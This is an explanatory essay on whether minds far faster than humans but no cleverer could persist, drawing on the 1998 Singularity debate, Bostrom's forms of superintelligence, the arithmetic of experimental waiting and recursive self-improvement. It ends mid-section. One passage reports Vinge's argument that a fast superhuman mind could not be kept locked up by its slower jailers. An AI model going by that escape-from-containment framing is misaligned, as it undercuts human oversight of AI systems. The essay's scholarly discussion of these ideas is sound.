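# Fast minds of ordinary human intelligence: whether they could last as a stage between humans and superintelligence

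## The question: can a mind be vastly faster than ours and no cleverer?

A mildly transhuman mind is a hypothetical mind with far more speed and computing power than a human brain but only about human cleverness. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, who used it in September 1998 during an online debate about the Singularity. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human minds drive progress and the old ways of predicting the future stop working. The economist Robin Hanson edited the debate, published as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and his invitees included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

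Yudkowsky's *List of Zone Barriers* (1998) gives fourteen reasons why superintelligences, minds far beyond the human level, might have little or nothing to do with humanity. The ninth is "Bottlenecks", levels at which improvement stalls because each gain no longer makes the next one possible. If a bottleneck lay just above the human level, he wrote, the world would fill with "Mildly Transhuman beings" that think "at amazing speeds with gigantic minds" but have "basically human smartness and personality", and these beings would last. He called this "improbability verging on blasphemy, a final Failure of Imagination", but he also labelled the entry "Slightly plausible" and allowed that he could be wrong.

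### Speed, copies, size and cleverness

"A more powerful mind" can mean one with more speed, more copies, greater size or more cleverness. A translator working on a long novel illustrates the differences. At 365 times human speed, she would finish a year's work in a day, but the translation would be the same. A hundred copies of her could translate a chapter each, but no chapter would be better for it. Size is how much memory and machinery one mind can use at once, so a larger mind might keep every line of the novel in view while choosing a single word. Cleverness, which some authors call "quality", is which problems a mind can solve or understand at all. A cleverer translator can decipher a script that her colleagues couldn't read however long they tried.

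These quantities do not convert into one another at any fixed rate. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, discusses how the problem-solving power of human populations scales and cites the chess match Garry Kasparov won against "The World". He also notes that human brains are around four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but credits most of the difference between the species to better algorithms.

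In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter calls the boundary between speed and intelligence non-trivial. He points out that many AI programs are "anytime algorithms", which return a better answer the longer they run. When such a program runs twice as fast, it makes better decisions in the same calendar time, which looks like intelligence from the outside. But he adds that on realistic learning problems, many of these programs level off below the best possible answer, and extra computation stops helping. He also asks whether, if two programs give identical outputs for identical inputs, the faster one is more intelligent.

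A workable test of whether a faster mind is also cleverer is to give the slower mind unlimited time. If the slower mind eventually solves the same problems, the two differ only in speed. Otherwise, they differ in cleverness. By this test, speed alone could produce work that onlookers would call genius. For example, no human could live long enough to solve alone a problem that takes 300 years of continuous work, but an equally clever mind running 1,000 times faster would solve it in under four months.

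### The standard vocabulary

Most later writers use Bostrom's terms. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on tasks that split into parallel parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. The guide compares the three, roughly, to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

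The guide also explains why one faster mind is usually better than many minds at normal speed. A person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner. Groups also have to spend effort on communication, and they need a task that can be divided. Their advantage is variety, since different members bring different knowledge, though a single fast mind could try varied approaches one after another.

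Bostrom holds that the forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at itself, but have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually produce the others. If he is right, a speed superintelligence has the means to become something cleverer, and it will stay as it is only if something stops it.

Vinge (1993) had drawn a similar line two decades earlier in *Technological Singularity*. To argue that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up, he asked the reader to imagine being a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. He called this fast-thinking kind of mind "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind at a higher clock speed. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what more it would be, and asked instead whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would ever reach a human insight.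 The science-fiction writer Charlie Stross (1998), in *(Ir)Relevance of Transhumanity in a Strong AI Future*, wrote that if human-equivalent minds can produce something qualitatively superior at all, then weakly superhuman ones probably will, and sooner than human onlookers expect.

Weak superhumanity and speed superintelligence are nearly the same idea. Yudkowsky's beings differ a little, because he gave them "gigantic minds" that were also fast but no cleverer than ours.

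### What a speedup does to time

A mind's speedup is how many times faster than a human it runs. Subjective time is time as the mind experiences it, and equals calendar time multiplied by the speedup. At a speedup of 1,000, a calendar day holds 1,000 days of thought, or about 2.7 years. At a speedup of a million, a subjective year takes about 32 seconds.

| Speedup | One calendar day holds | One year of thought takes | A one-week experiment feels like |
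|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 8.8 hours | 19 years |
| 10,000 | 27 years | 53 minutes | 190 years |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 32 seconds | 19,000 years |

Figures of this size come from comparing electronics with neurons. Bostrom's book puts digital components at ten million times the speed of neurons. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a much lower estimate for thought. If a computer needs a thousand transistor flips in sequence to capture what a single neural spike does, hardware that existed in 2025 could still allow human-style thought at 10,000 times human speed. This estimate covers only what the hardware permits and assumes that somebody knows how to write the program.

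The last column of the table shows the drawback of speed, which is that the mind accelerates while the glassware, the factory and the human colleague stay slow. Hutter argues that if only the thinker speeds up, it does more thinking between observations, so its decisions become better reasoned but less well informed. Speeding up only the surroundings has the opposite effect. If both speed up together, as in a simulated world where the inhabitants and their environment run on the same computer, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down, and people outside would look to them "slower (but not dumber)".

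### Good's explosion, and an explosion of speed alone

The main reason to doubt that fast, ordinary minds would stay ordinary goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

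Good's argument starts from a machine that is already cleverer than people. A mildly transhuman mind is not obviously such a machine, and Good himself gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation while leaving imagination to man. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that Good had assumed far more than an explosion needs. Whether speed alone is enough to start one is a separate matter, and an argument of Yudkowsky's from 1996, which Hutter quotes, shows why it gets confusing. Assume that computing speed doubles for every two years of research work. Once human-level machines do the research, the next doubling takes two calendar years. The machines now think twice as fast, so the doubling after that takes one year, then six months, then three. The sum is

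2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which speed is, on paper, infinite. Physics would call a halt well before that, as Hutter says. But no mind got any cleverer at any step in the series. Hutter therefore calls this a speed explosion and refuses to equate it with an intelligence explosion. By 2013 Yudkowsky did not think that the scenario mattered much in practice, because he expected better algorithms to bring larger returns than faster hardware, and he wrote that sped-up humans "would not constitute superintelligences".

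Recent versions of the idea often count the total amount of thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and estimates that the cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster. It argues that once the AI total begins to rival the human total, overall research effort will grow fast enough to produce a century's worth of technology in under ten years. This total combines labour from speed, copies and cleverness, so that technology could arrive without showing whether any single mind had become cleverer than a person.

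### Could exist, could exist for a while, could remain

Arguments about fast minds of ordinary human intelligence tend to combine three separate claims. The first is that such minds could exist, because nothing prevents a mind of human ability from running a thousand times faster than a brain. The second is that they could exist for a while, as a stage between humans and something cleverer. The third and strongest is that they could last, with no superintelligence following them, or none for a very long time. Building one would prove the first claim but not the other two.

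Yudkowsky's scorn fell on the idea that they would remain. He was noticeably softer about a temporary stage. The futurist Max More had said that he fully expected human-level AI but doubted that it would jump at once to drastic superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered in a companion essay, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), and conceded part of the point. If an AI's intelligence, its efficiency and its supply of computing power happened to balance in just the wrong way, it might sit at the human level for years, and he put the upper limit at ten. (The AI in that passage has no computing power to spare, so it isn't one of his fast beings. The concession is about a pause at human level, whatever the speed.)

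To call the stage "stable" therefore means little until somebody supplies a clock and a cause.

It matters whether a period is measured in calendar time or subjective time, because the two can differ a millionfold. Hanson said during the debate that he disagreed with Vinge mainly about timing, since most people would accept that what Vinge expected within a few years could happen over a billion. He was referring only to calendar time. Vinge's own estimates of how long a mind could last differ widely when converted to the same measure. He guessed that a mind running a million times faster than its captors would "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time. Later in the same essay, he supposed that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. At a millionfold speedup, three weeks of outside time is about 57,000 years of thought, and three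 thousand years of thought takes little more than a calendar day. Perhaps he had different kinds of failure in mind, but he derived neither figure, and both are best read as guesses.

Yudkowsky's entries give three causes, and each behaves differently on the two clocks. The first is a natural limit, meaning that minds may be unable to become much cleverer. Hutter's example is a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, where any competent player finds perfect play, and after that minds can differ only in speed and information. Such a limit would hold forever on both clocks. Yudkowsky marked it "Not plausible" for the real world. Hutter doubted that humans are near the limit but did not rule it out.

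Hard engineering, the bottleneck in the original quotation, is another cause. The length of the stage then depends on what the next step requires. If it requires thought, minds running 1,000 times faster than ours can do a thousand years of research in one calendar year. If it requires a chip factory that takes five years to build, the delay is still five calendar years, and the fast minds experience 5,000. Even a real bottleneck may hold back only one design. Yudkowsky observed in 2013 that a particular AI might need centuries to reach superintelligence and would then be irrelevant, because some project that started later would get there first.

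The stage might also last if somebody decided to stop there. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky imagined all of humanity upgrading itself in step, or a group with an overwhelming lead in nanotechnology (machinery that builds things from the molecule up) confiscating everyone else's advanced technology for a thousand years. He called both "Very slightly plausible" and expected cheating to break the first. Vinge was equally sceptical of bans, arguing that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that whoever forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

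Three questions apply to any candidate, whether it is a chess program, a language model or an emulation (a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would). What does it gain from speed without becoming cleverer? Does speed make it cleverer, either because long thought reaches answers that short thought cannot, or because the mind uses its time to build a better one? And how long does the in-between stage last, both by the calendar and for the minds themselves? At a million times human speed, a stage lasting two days by the calendar would last about 5,500 years for the minds living through it.

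## A dog and a scientist, both sped up

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed without changing it in any other way. He asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would "add up to any human insight". He didn't answer, but he clearly expected readers to say no. At a speedup of a million, the thousand years would take under nine hours.

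It seems obvious that speed multiplies whatever a mind already does. A student who learns one theorem a month would learn a thousand a month if she ran a thousand times faster, but a dog, which learns none, would still learn none. Nobody can run the experiment. Dogs have lived beside people for more than ten thousand years without learning geometry, but each lived for only about a decade and could pass on very little, so their record is weak evidence about a single dog that lives for a thousand years.

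The thought experiment about the dog therefore supports only the conclusion that extra time cannot replace an ability a mind lacks. It doesn't show that humans have a gap like the dog's. We can see what the dog is missing because we have it. If we have a similar gap, we are no better placed to notice it than the dog is, and the thought experiment gives us no way to check.

Vinge himself believed there was a gap between sped-up human minds and strong superhumanity. In September 1998 he joined Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) in debating the Singularity on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists. He wrote that raising the clock rate of uploads, human minds copied into computers, would give "only weak superhumanity", and that the uploads "would not become much greater within themselves". Even if they were immortal, they would stay within the limits of the original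 blueprint, though he granted that they would look superhuman from the outside.

### Changing the program instead of the speed

In an aside in the 1993 paper, Vinge says the result might be different if the dog's mind were "cleverly rewired" before it was sped up. He left the aside out of the later magazine version.

*Genius dogs* (Bostrom 1997) describes a comic scheme for making a dog's brain useful without rewiring it. Bostrom would train twenty poodles to carry out the basic operations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one simple step at a time. Each dog would get its input from coloured lights and answer by pushing with its paw. Bostrom guessed that poodles could learn this in a few months. He would then upload them to an enormous computer and show them a virtual tape with the instructions written on it, so that they had nothing to remember.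 Bored dogs make mistakes, but they don't all get bored at once, so the majority's answer would count and any dissenter would get a virtual electric shock. Given enough speed, the dogs could run any program, including a simulation of a human genius's brain.

None of the poodles would understand what the genius was thinking, because they only carry out the steps of the program, which is where the cleverness lies. Bostrom likewise claimed that a person with scrap paper, patience and enough speed could be a superintelligence "provided she run an appropriate program". The test of giving a slower mind unlimited time therefore separates speed from cleverness only if that mind has to find the method itself. If someone else may supply the method, any mind that can follow simple instructions will pass, including a poodle's.

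The futurist Alexander Chislenko applied the point to computer hardware in the 1998 debate that Hanson edited. He imagined that programmers could already model a small insect's intelligence, and that in forty years they would have a million times the memory and speed. "All we'll get is a lot of very fast insects", he wrote. Anything better would require better design methods, which would have to come from slow humans or from automated evolution, in which programs vary and the most successful survive. Chislenko thought evolution had great promise but would often be slow too. Each generation of a spaceship's control system takes a long time to test, and nobody wants to try random variants on a nuclear power plant.

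His insects stay insects because he holds their program fixed. A program that learns can use extra hardware in ways a fixed program can't, so his forecast depends on nobody finding a good enough learning program.

### Max More's superfast human

Vinge reported that most people he spoke to found human-level machine intelligence harder to believe in than the step from there to superintelligence. By contrast, in his comment for the 1998 debate, More took human-level AI for granted and expected weak superhumanity to follow easily, since engineers would only have to speed up the processing. He doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow, and doubted even more that the world would change within days or weeks of its arrival.

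In his account, superfast humans would still have limited imaginations and struggle with long chains of reasoning. They would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and they would need the cooperation of slower minds. A few of them would make little difference to the world. Millions of them, collaborating on science, technology and better organisations, would bring "impressively swift improvements", but no radical break with the past.

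More also wrote that fast minds might not use their time to become cleverer, because they might find other pursuits just as interesting. Human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. One AI may think much faster than one person, but a community of people can make up for that by dividing the research. He concluded that "without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence", faster thinking would make no major difference, and enormous improvements might take "years or decades or even centuries".

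Some of More's argument is weaker than it looks. Cognitive science was about forty years old in 1998, and a mind at 1,000 times human speed would live through forty years in about two weeks. The failure of human scientists by that date is therefore poor evidence about what several thousand years of work would achieve. Dividing up research helps only where the parts are independent, so when each idea builds on the last, a thousand people working for a year can't replace a thousand years of work. More's call for better ideas is stronger, but he gives no reason why very long thought couldn't supply them. He also measures his centuries in calendar time, and at a speedup of 1,000, one century allows 100,000 years of thought. Yudkowsky, in his reply to More, allowed a pause at human level of ten years at most.

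The rest of the comment is about institutions, and there More's case is better. He expected even a superintelligence to need money and other people's cooperation, and to work mostly at the pace of the slower organisations around it. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to rebuild their processes around the machines. He made an exception for a world that already had advanced robotics and nanotechnology, where physical change could go faster. He forecast "a Surge, not a Singularity", though he acknowledged he might be wrong. In a later dialogue, More and Kurzweil again distinguished a Singularity "seen as a surge" from versions that involve an instantaneous break.

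The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued in the same debate that anyone who got far ahead of humanity would still depend on the rest of us for physical power. Vinge thought it plausible that such minds would soon have their own infrastructure. If he is right, slow colleagues would hold fast minds back only temporarily, because fast minds could work with each other, but slow chemical reactions would be harder to replace.

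### One jump in output, or lasting growth

Hanson, an economist, argued that a faster clock makes calculation cheaper, which lowers the cost of some kinds of production and raises the output of the world economy once. If a sudden speedup increased output by half in an economy that doubles every 23 years, everyone would be richer that year, but the economy would then go back to doubling every 23 years from a higher starting point. Hanson found little support in the research on economic growth for any simple link between growth rates and either intelligence or clock speed. He noted that computers had made engineers much more capable, but their design tasks had also become harder, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had not accelerated.

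On the mailing list, Hanson also pointed out that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and that computers had become far faster over the last century without much effect on the rate of progress. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total brainpower to matter. He suggested that once they exceeded human brainpower thousands or millions of times over, problem-solving might increase by a similar factor. Hanson allowed that this might be a plausible way to think about growth, but he estimated that the economy would then double about every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Finney also pictured laboratories producing ideas far faster than society could adopt them. Hanson answered that people have always had more ideas than they could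 implement.

His argument is most convincing for the thinking that goes into making goods. But if research also speeds up, more new ideas arrive each year, and growth stays higher as long as new ideas don't become correspondingly harder to find.

In a later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson expects a discontinuity more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and names human-level machine intelligence as a technology that could cause it. This is consistent with the argument above, because he imagines machine workers by the billion, and copying workers has a different effect from speeding them up. Manufacturers can go on adding workers year after year, while a single increase in clock speed happens once. Already in 1998, Hanson expected a spurt of growth once biology no longer limited how fast the workforce could multiply.

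### The arithmetic of waiting

In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, published *Thinkism* on his website, The Technium. The title is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that nobody will discover how cells age by thinking about the existing literature, because the data needed to form the right hypothesis don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and the slow metabolism of a cell "cannot be sped up". Even if physicists became a thousand times smarter, they would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly was writing about minds cleverer than ours, but his argument also applies to minds that are only faster, which would have to wait for the same experiments.

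Even the scenario he ridicules includes a delay. In it, a new superintelligence works out how to design artificial proteins within hours, emails orders to several laboratories, and receives the products by FedEx two days later. To a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, those two days would be like five and a half years.

Kelly put no numbers on the effect, but it is easy to calculate:

calendar time = waiting time + thinking time ÷ speedup

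Suppose a project takes ten years, with three spent waiting for cells to grow or equipment to arrive and seven spent thinking. At a speedup of 1,000, the seven years of thinking shrink to about two and a half days, but the three years of waiting remain. The project takes just over three years, so it finishes about 3.3 times faster. Raising the speedup to a million saves only another two and a half days. Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law.

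The table gives the overall gain for a ten-year project with different amounts of waiting.

| Waiting time within the ten years | Gain at a speedup of 10 | Gain at 1,000 | Gain at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 year | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| About 5 weeks | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| None | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

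The scientist who runs at 1,000 times human speed would experience three calendar years of waiting as 3,000 years. In that time she could do the thinking for more than 400 projects of the same size, and all of them would finish after about three calendar years if there were enough laboratories to run the experiments. When a project is mostly waiting, faster thinking does little to shorten it, but it can greatly increase the number of projects completed in the same period.

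### How far the waiting can shrink

The formula treats waiting time as fixed, which Kelly's critics deny. *Think Twice* (2013), a direct reply to him, lists ways to reduce the wait: running experiments faster, making them smaller, running many at once, and choosing better ones.

The essay's best example is a laboratory robot that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at the same time. If each test took a day, the robot would finish in one day, while running the tests one after another would take more than four years. But this works only when the experimenter can specify all the tests in advance. If each result determines what to try next, the tests have to run in sequence, and adding more robots doesn't save time.

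Making experiments smaller can shorten their steps. *Think Twice* suggests dropping a diamond grain the size of a cell in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Tower of Pisa. With better sensors, ten cells might also provide data that once required a million. Neither approach helps much in finding out how a treatment affects people over twenty years.

Choosing experiments well is the reply that depends most on cleverness. A higher intelligence, the essay argues, might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one needs a thousand to learn. A mind that is only faster can't get all of that advantage. It can spend a century deciding which experiment to run next, and would surely waste fewer experiments than a hurried human team, but it may still miss the decisive one that a cleverer mind would see. If a century of deliberation cut the three years of waiting in the example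 to one, the project would finish about nine times faster instead of 3.3, even including the five weeks or so of calendar time that the century takes.

People of ordinary intelligence have shortened such delays before. *Think Twice* points to the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers appeared within six years, and guesses that innovation was three to four times faster than before the war. It attributes the speedup to money, more scientists, harder work and closer contact between scientists. The list overstates what the war produced, since engineers had working radar and jet engines before it began, and the essay acknowledges that its estimate is subjective. Still, cells and metals behaved the same way in 1943 as in 1933, so much of the peacetime delay must have come from something other than the speed of physical processes.

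Some historical delays seem to have involved very little waiting for nature. According to the essay, the Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first historic flight took place in 1783. A Greek device of about thirty bronze gears, dated to around 100 BC, had no equal in complexity for more than 1,400 years. If the missing ingredient was an idea, these are delays that speed alone could have shortened, because people no cleverer than the Greeks eventually had the idea. (The essay concedes that nobody knows the real cause in the case of the gears. Greek society may simply have been too small or too unstable to keep producing such things.)

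Simulation is a more ambitious reply. Once experiments have confirmed a model of some part of the world, fast minds can run the model at their own speed without going back to the real thing. The essay compares this to bridge design, where engineers now calculate from known physical laws. Kelly returned to the argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, also on The Technium. He wrote that a simulation runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and that a model of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. Somebody also has to check the model against its subject, in calendar time. Kelly accepts that simplified models can help identify the most promising paths, so the two positions are fairly close. Which one applies depends on how well people understand the subject. Engineers know what they can safely omit from a model of a bridge, but nobody yet knows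 this for ageing.

The waiting almost disappears in mathematics and in much of software. A proof requires no lab experiments, so a mathematician at 1,000 times human speed could finish a ten-year proof in under four days. Programmers still have to run their programs to see whether they work. If a test takes an hour on a computer that has not become faster, it would feel like about six weeks to a programmer at that speed.

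Software matters more than most fields here, because fast minds trying to build cleverer ones would be writing software. Kelly argues that thinkism fails there too, since inventing new kinds of minds takes experiments, data, and trial and error as well as intelligence. He may well be right that all of these are needed, but a trial on a computer can take minutes where a trial on a living body takes years, so his examples from biology don't show how long experiments on new minds would take.

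### Murphy's Counterpoint

Everything so far assumes that thinking goes well at high speed. In his response to More, Vinge sketched a future in which better hardware stops being much use. He asked readers to pretend that it was 2050, that nobody had ever built a machine as intelligent as a person, and that they had to explain why this had been obvious all along. His suggested explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system grows in proportion to the logarithm of its hardware's effectiveness (speed, bandwidth and memory).

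Under a logarithmic rule, multiplying the hardware by a given factor always adds the same amount of effectiveness. If ten times the hardware adds one unit, a thousand times adds three units and a million times adds six. The second thousandfold increase adds as much as the first, although it takes a thousand times as much hardware. If computers doubled in power every two years, software would improve slowly and at a constant rate.

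Vinge said he was not claiming the principle was true. He called his wording "a bungle" because he had given no way of measuring how effective a software system is. In the story he told around it, every attempt to build a very large system collapses under its own complexity, and the Year 2000 bug is only the first famous case. He did take that kind of failure seriously. When he ranked the possible futures for Finney and colleagues that September, he put a very rapid takeoff first and "no Singularity" second, in which people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity. He added that betting on any of this was foolish.

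Nobody in the scenario builds even a human-level machine, so it doesn't reach mildly transhuman minds. But if a similar rule took hold just after machines reached human level, the result would be close to the bottleneck Yudkowsky described in 1998, in which speed and memory keep multiplying but add little to cleverness.

Vinge also described how to tell which outcome to expect. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if programmers continued to build systems by deterministic engineering, but would expect the Singularity if the most powerful systems began to depend on unpredictable, biological methods, so that they were best described in the language of animals. The later success of neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming their behaviour line by line, fits the second description much better.

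## The beings of "Mother of Storms" and the charge of failed imagination

Yudkowsky thought More's doubt about a quick jump to superintelligence was the best objection in the 1998 debate. Contributors had only 1,500 words each, so Yudkowsky answered More and several others at length in *Singularity Analysis*, which he described as a series of educated guesses. *Singularity Analysis* follows the reply to More with a longer version of Yudkowsky's list of Zone Barriers, the version that includes the "Mildly Transhuman" beings.

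When Yudkowsky posted the shorter version to the Extropians, he hoped that science-fiction authors would find it useful, and most entries name a novel set in the kind of world the entry describes. One barrier comes from Vinge's own fiction, in which superhuman thought is possible only at the edge of the galaxy. Yudkowsky admired its audacity but marked it "Not plausible". He gave his highest rating, "Moderate probability", to two barriers that do not limit minds. Superintelligences might leave the universe, or they might conclude that no goal has value and stop acting.

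Two of the essay's sixteen entries would produce fast minds of ordinary intelligence. Under "Bottlenecks", Yudkowsky allowed that improvement could stall at almost any point on the way to superintelligence, but he expected few stalls near the human level. He also thought that technologies for building better computers quickly, such as nanotechnology, lay only a little beyond that level. The premise of "Basic upper limit" is that no mind can be much cleverer than a human. He called this "just a different excuse for not doing anything interesting" with the supposed transhumans. He nicknamed the results "humans with pointy brains", by analogy with the aliens in Star Trek, which he considered prime examples of bad aliens.

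He conceded that an upper limit is superficially plausible, since nobody has seen a transhuman mind. His main argument against it was that people like him had already sketched dozens of interesting uses for large amounts of computing power. This is a weak argument, because a fast mind of ordinary cleverness could also find plenty to do with a large computer.

Both entries point to the same novel, John Barnes's *Mother of Storms*.

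### The enhanced minds in the novel

Barnes published the book in 1994 and set it in 2028. A nuclear strike on illegal weapons in the Arctic seabed releases vast amounts of methane, the oceans warm, and hurricanes wreck entire countries. By then, engineers can connect brains directly to computers. According to William Stoddard's review in Black Gate, *A Storm of Another Kind*, programs for optimising other programs cross the connection and start optimising human brains. Two characters, the astronaut Louie Tynan and the computer expert Carla Tynan, undergo what Stoddard calls "a kind of apotheosis". Both outlive their bodies, and they cool the Earth with ice from a comet they fetch from beyond Pluto.

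Reviewers described these two as more than ordinary people with fast computers. Publishers Weekly (1994) called Louie "superintelligent, perhaps superhuman". The reviewer for NESFA, the New England Science Fiction Association, liked how Barnes handled their growing transcendence, but found it a bit of a cop-out to end the story just as humanity approached Vinge's Singularity. The reviewer also asked who could write about a true Singularity anyway. Daddoo (2013), in a reader's review, complained that Barnes explains very little about how the joining of minds and computers works or what its limits are.

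Yudkowsky's complaint was similar to NESFA's. He was especially disappointed that Barnes used such beings to finish a novel that "could just as easily end in Singularity". But he rated their cleverness much lower than the reviewers did, and wrote that beings of this kind in science fiction are "no smarter than Kimball Kinnison".

Kinnison is the hero of E. E. Smith's Lensman stories, which began to appear in 1937. He is an officer of the Galactic Patrol who wears a device that makes him telepathic, and an ancient alien race trains his mind until he is among the most powerful beings in the galaxy. He still reasons like a brave and resourceful policeman. The point of the jibe is that an author can add any amount of mental power to a character without making him cleverer. (It is a little hard on Smith, whose series also contains minds well above Kinnison's, including those of his own children.)

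Four days after posting the list, Yudkowsky named *Mother of Storms* among the fictional models of the Singularity that people could usefully debate. So even he did not consistently treat the novel as a story about minds stuck at the human level.

### Why stories are full of such minds

*Plenty of Room Above Us*, a 2011 chapter from an online book about the intelligence explosion, gives two reasons why machines in films tend to have roughly human intelligence. People imagine non-humans as humans with a few odd features, and writers struggle to create characters smarter than themselves.

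Barnes could spend weeks working out a plan that Louie Tynan thinks of in a second, so a novelist can portray great speed quite faithfully. But any plan that a fictional superintelligence explains to the reader was thought of by a human being, so it is within human reach given unlimited time. An author can only portray greater cleverness by showing its results and leaving out how anyone achieved them.

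This explains why fiction has so many mildly transhuman minds, but it doesn't make them less likely in reality. Novels are full of people falling in love because readers enjoy it, and people also fall in love in real life. At most, the writer's difficulty means we shouldn't count the popularity of such beings in stories as evidence that they are likely.

The charge of failed imagination can also be made against Yudkowsky, who dismissed sharp, absolute limits to intelligence partly because he could "see no arguments in support" of them. If someone can't think of anything that would hold a mind at the human level, there may be no such thing, or they may have overlooked it.

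### Human level as a point on a long scale

There is a better argument than the one about novelists. *Plenty of Room Above Us* describes human intelligence as a narrow range that evolution reached by accident, because of limits such as slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. The gap between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny next to the gap between the village idiot and a mouse, though it looks large to us. If minds can lie anywhere on such a long scale, there is no particular reason why a machine that stops improving should stop within the human range, and anyone who predicts that it will has to explain why.

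The chapter lists several ways a machine could exceed a brain. Signals travel along our nerve fibres at 75 metres per second or less, while a machine could send them at the speed of light, about four million times faster. A brain can't quickly do any computation that needs more than about a hundred sequential steps. The skull and the brain's energy use limit its size, while designers could build an AI as large as a city. A machine could also inspect and edit its own methods of thinking, which people can hardly do at all.

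Mildly transhuman minds make this argument harder to reject. They are fast and gigantic by definition, so slow neurons and small skulls no longer limit them. If those two limits kept human intelligence at its current level, removing them should have made these minds smarter than us. If they remain at our level, something else must be keeping them there, most likely something about how minds work.

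The argument has a gap, though, because nobody has defined the scale. In *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*, a page of readers' comments on one of Yudkowsky's versions of the argument, one reader accepts the order of the minds along the line but asks whether Einstein is 20% smarter than the commenter, three times smarter, or ten times. Each answer could be right on some scale. If the human range took up a hundredth of the line and a machine were equally likely to stop anywhere on it, the chance of its stopping among us would be 1%, but without a scale the hundredth is made up. The step just above us could also be far harder than all the steps below, however short it looks in a diagram.

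A machine's level of intelligence may also depend on ours. An emulation would start at exactly the human level because it is a copy of a human, not by coincidence, but something would still have to keep it there.

### How each gain pays for the next

Yudkowsky modeled what such a cause could look like. In his model, any AI able to improve itself, which he called a "seed AI", has three properties. Power is the raw computing power available to it. Efficiency is how much intelligence its program gets out of a given amount of power. Intelligence here means the ability to do useful things with code or to invent technology.

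Power and efficiency together determine intelligence. The AI can't yet design better chips, so its power stays fixed in the short run. But it can improve its own code, which raises its efficiency and makes it more intelligent on the same computer. It can then use the extra intelligence to improve the code again.

Whether this continues depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. As a simplified example, suppose every gain in intelligence makes possible another gain *r* times as large. If the first gain is 10 points on some scale, the total is

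10 × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …) = 10 ÷ (1 − r), provided that r is less than 1.

| Size of each gain compared with the last (r) | Total improvement after a first gain of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

When r is small, the AI improves a little and then stalls, which is Yudkowsky's bottleneck. When r reaches 1, every gain produces another at least as large, so improvement continues. He called this the "Transcend Point". In his version r changes as the AI improves, so an AI could improve quickly for a while and then stall.

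Hanson found the argument muddled and restated it in symbols, with P for power, O for code optimisation and I for intelligence. The AI divides its effort among the three, and its rate of progress on each depends on the current values of all three. Yudkowsky (1998) accepted this translation in a message that he forwarded to the mailing list on 1 October. He wrote that a complete bottleneck is a state in which the AI can't redesign its chips, optimise its existing abilities or design new ones, so all three rates are zero.

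A mildly transhuman mind would be in that state with an enormous value of P. The essay suggests that a stalled AI could make its searches wider and deeper, which would slow it tenfold but amount to a tenfold increase in power. If this worked, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would become cleverer and still think 100 times faster than we do. Yudkowsky warned that it might fail when the stall has "deep reasons of architecture", meaning a problem in how the parts of the mind fit together. A lasting stage of fast human-level minds would therefore require a design flaw that wider searching doesn't repair, because a shortage of computing power can't explain it.

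### A stall below us, then a snap

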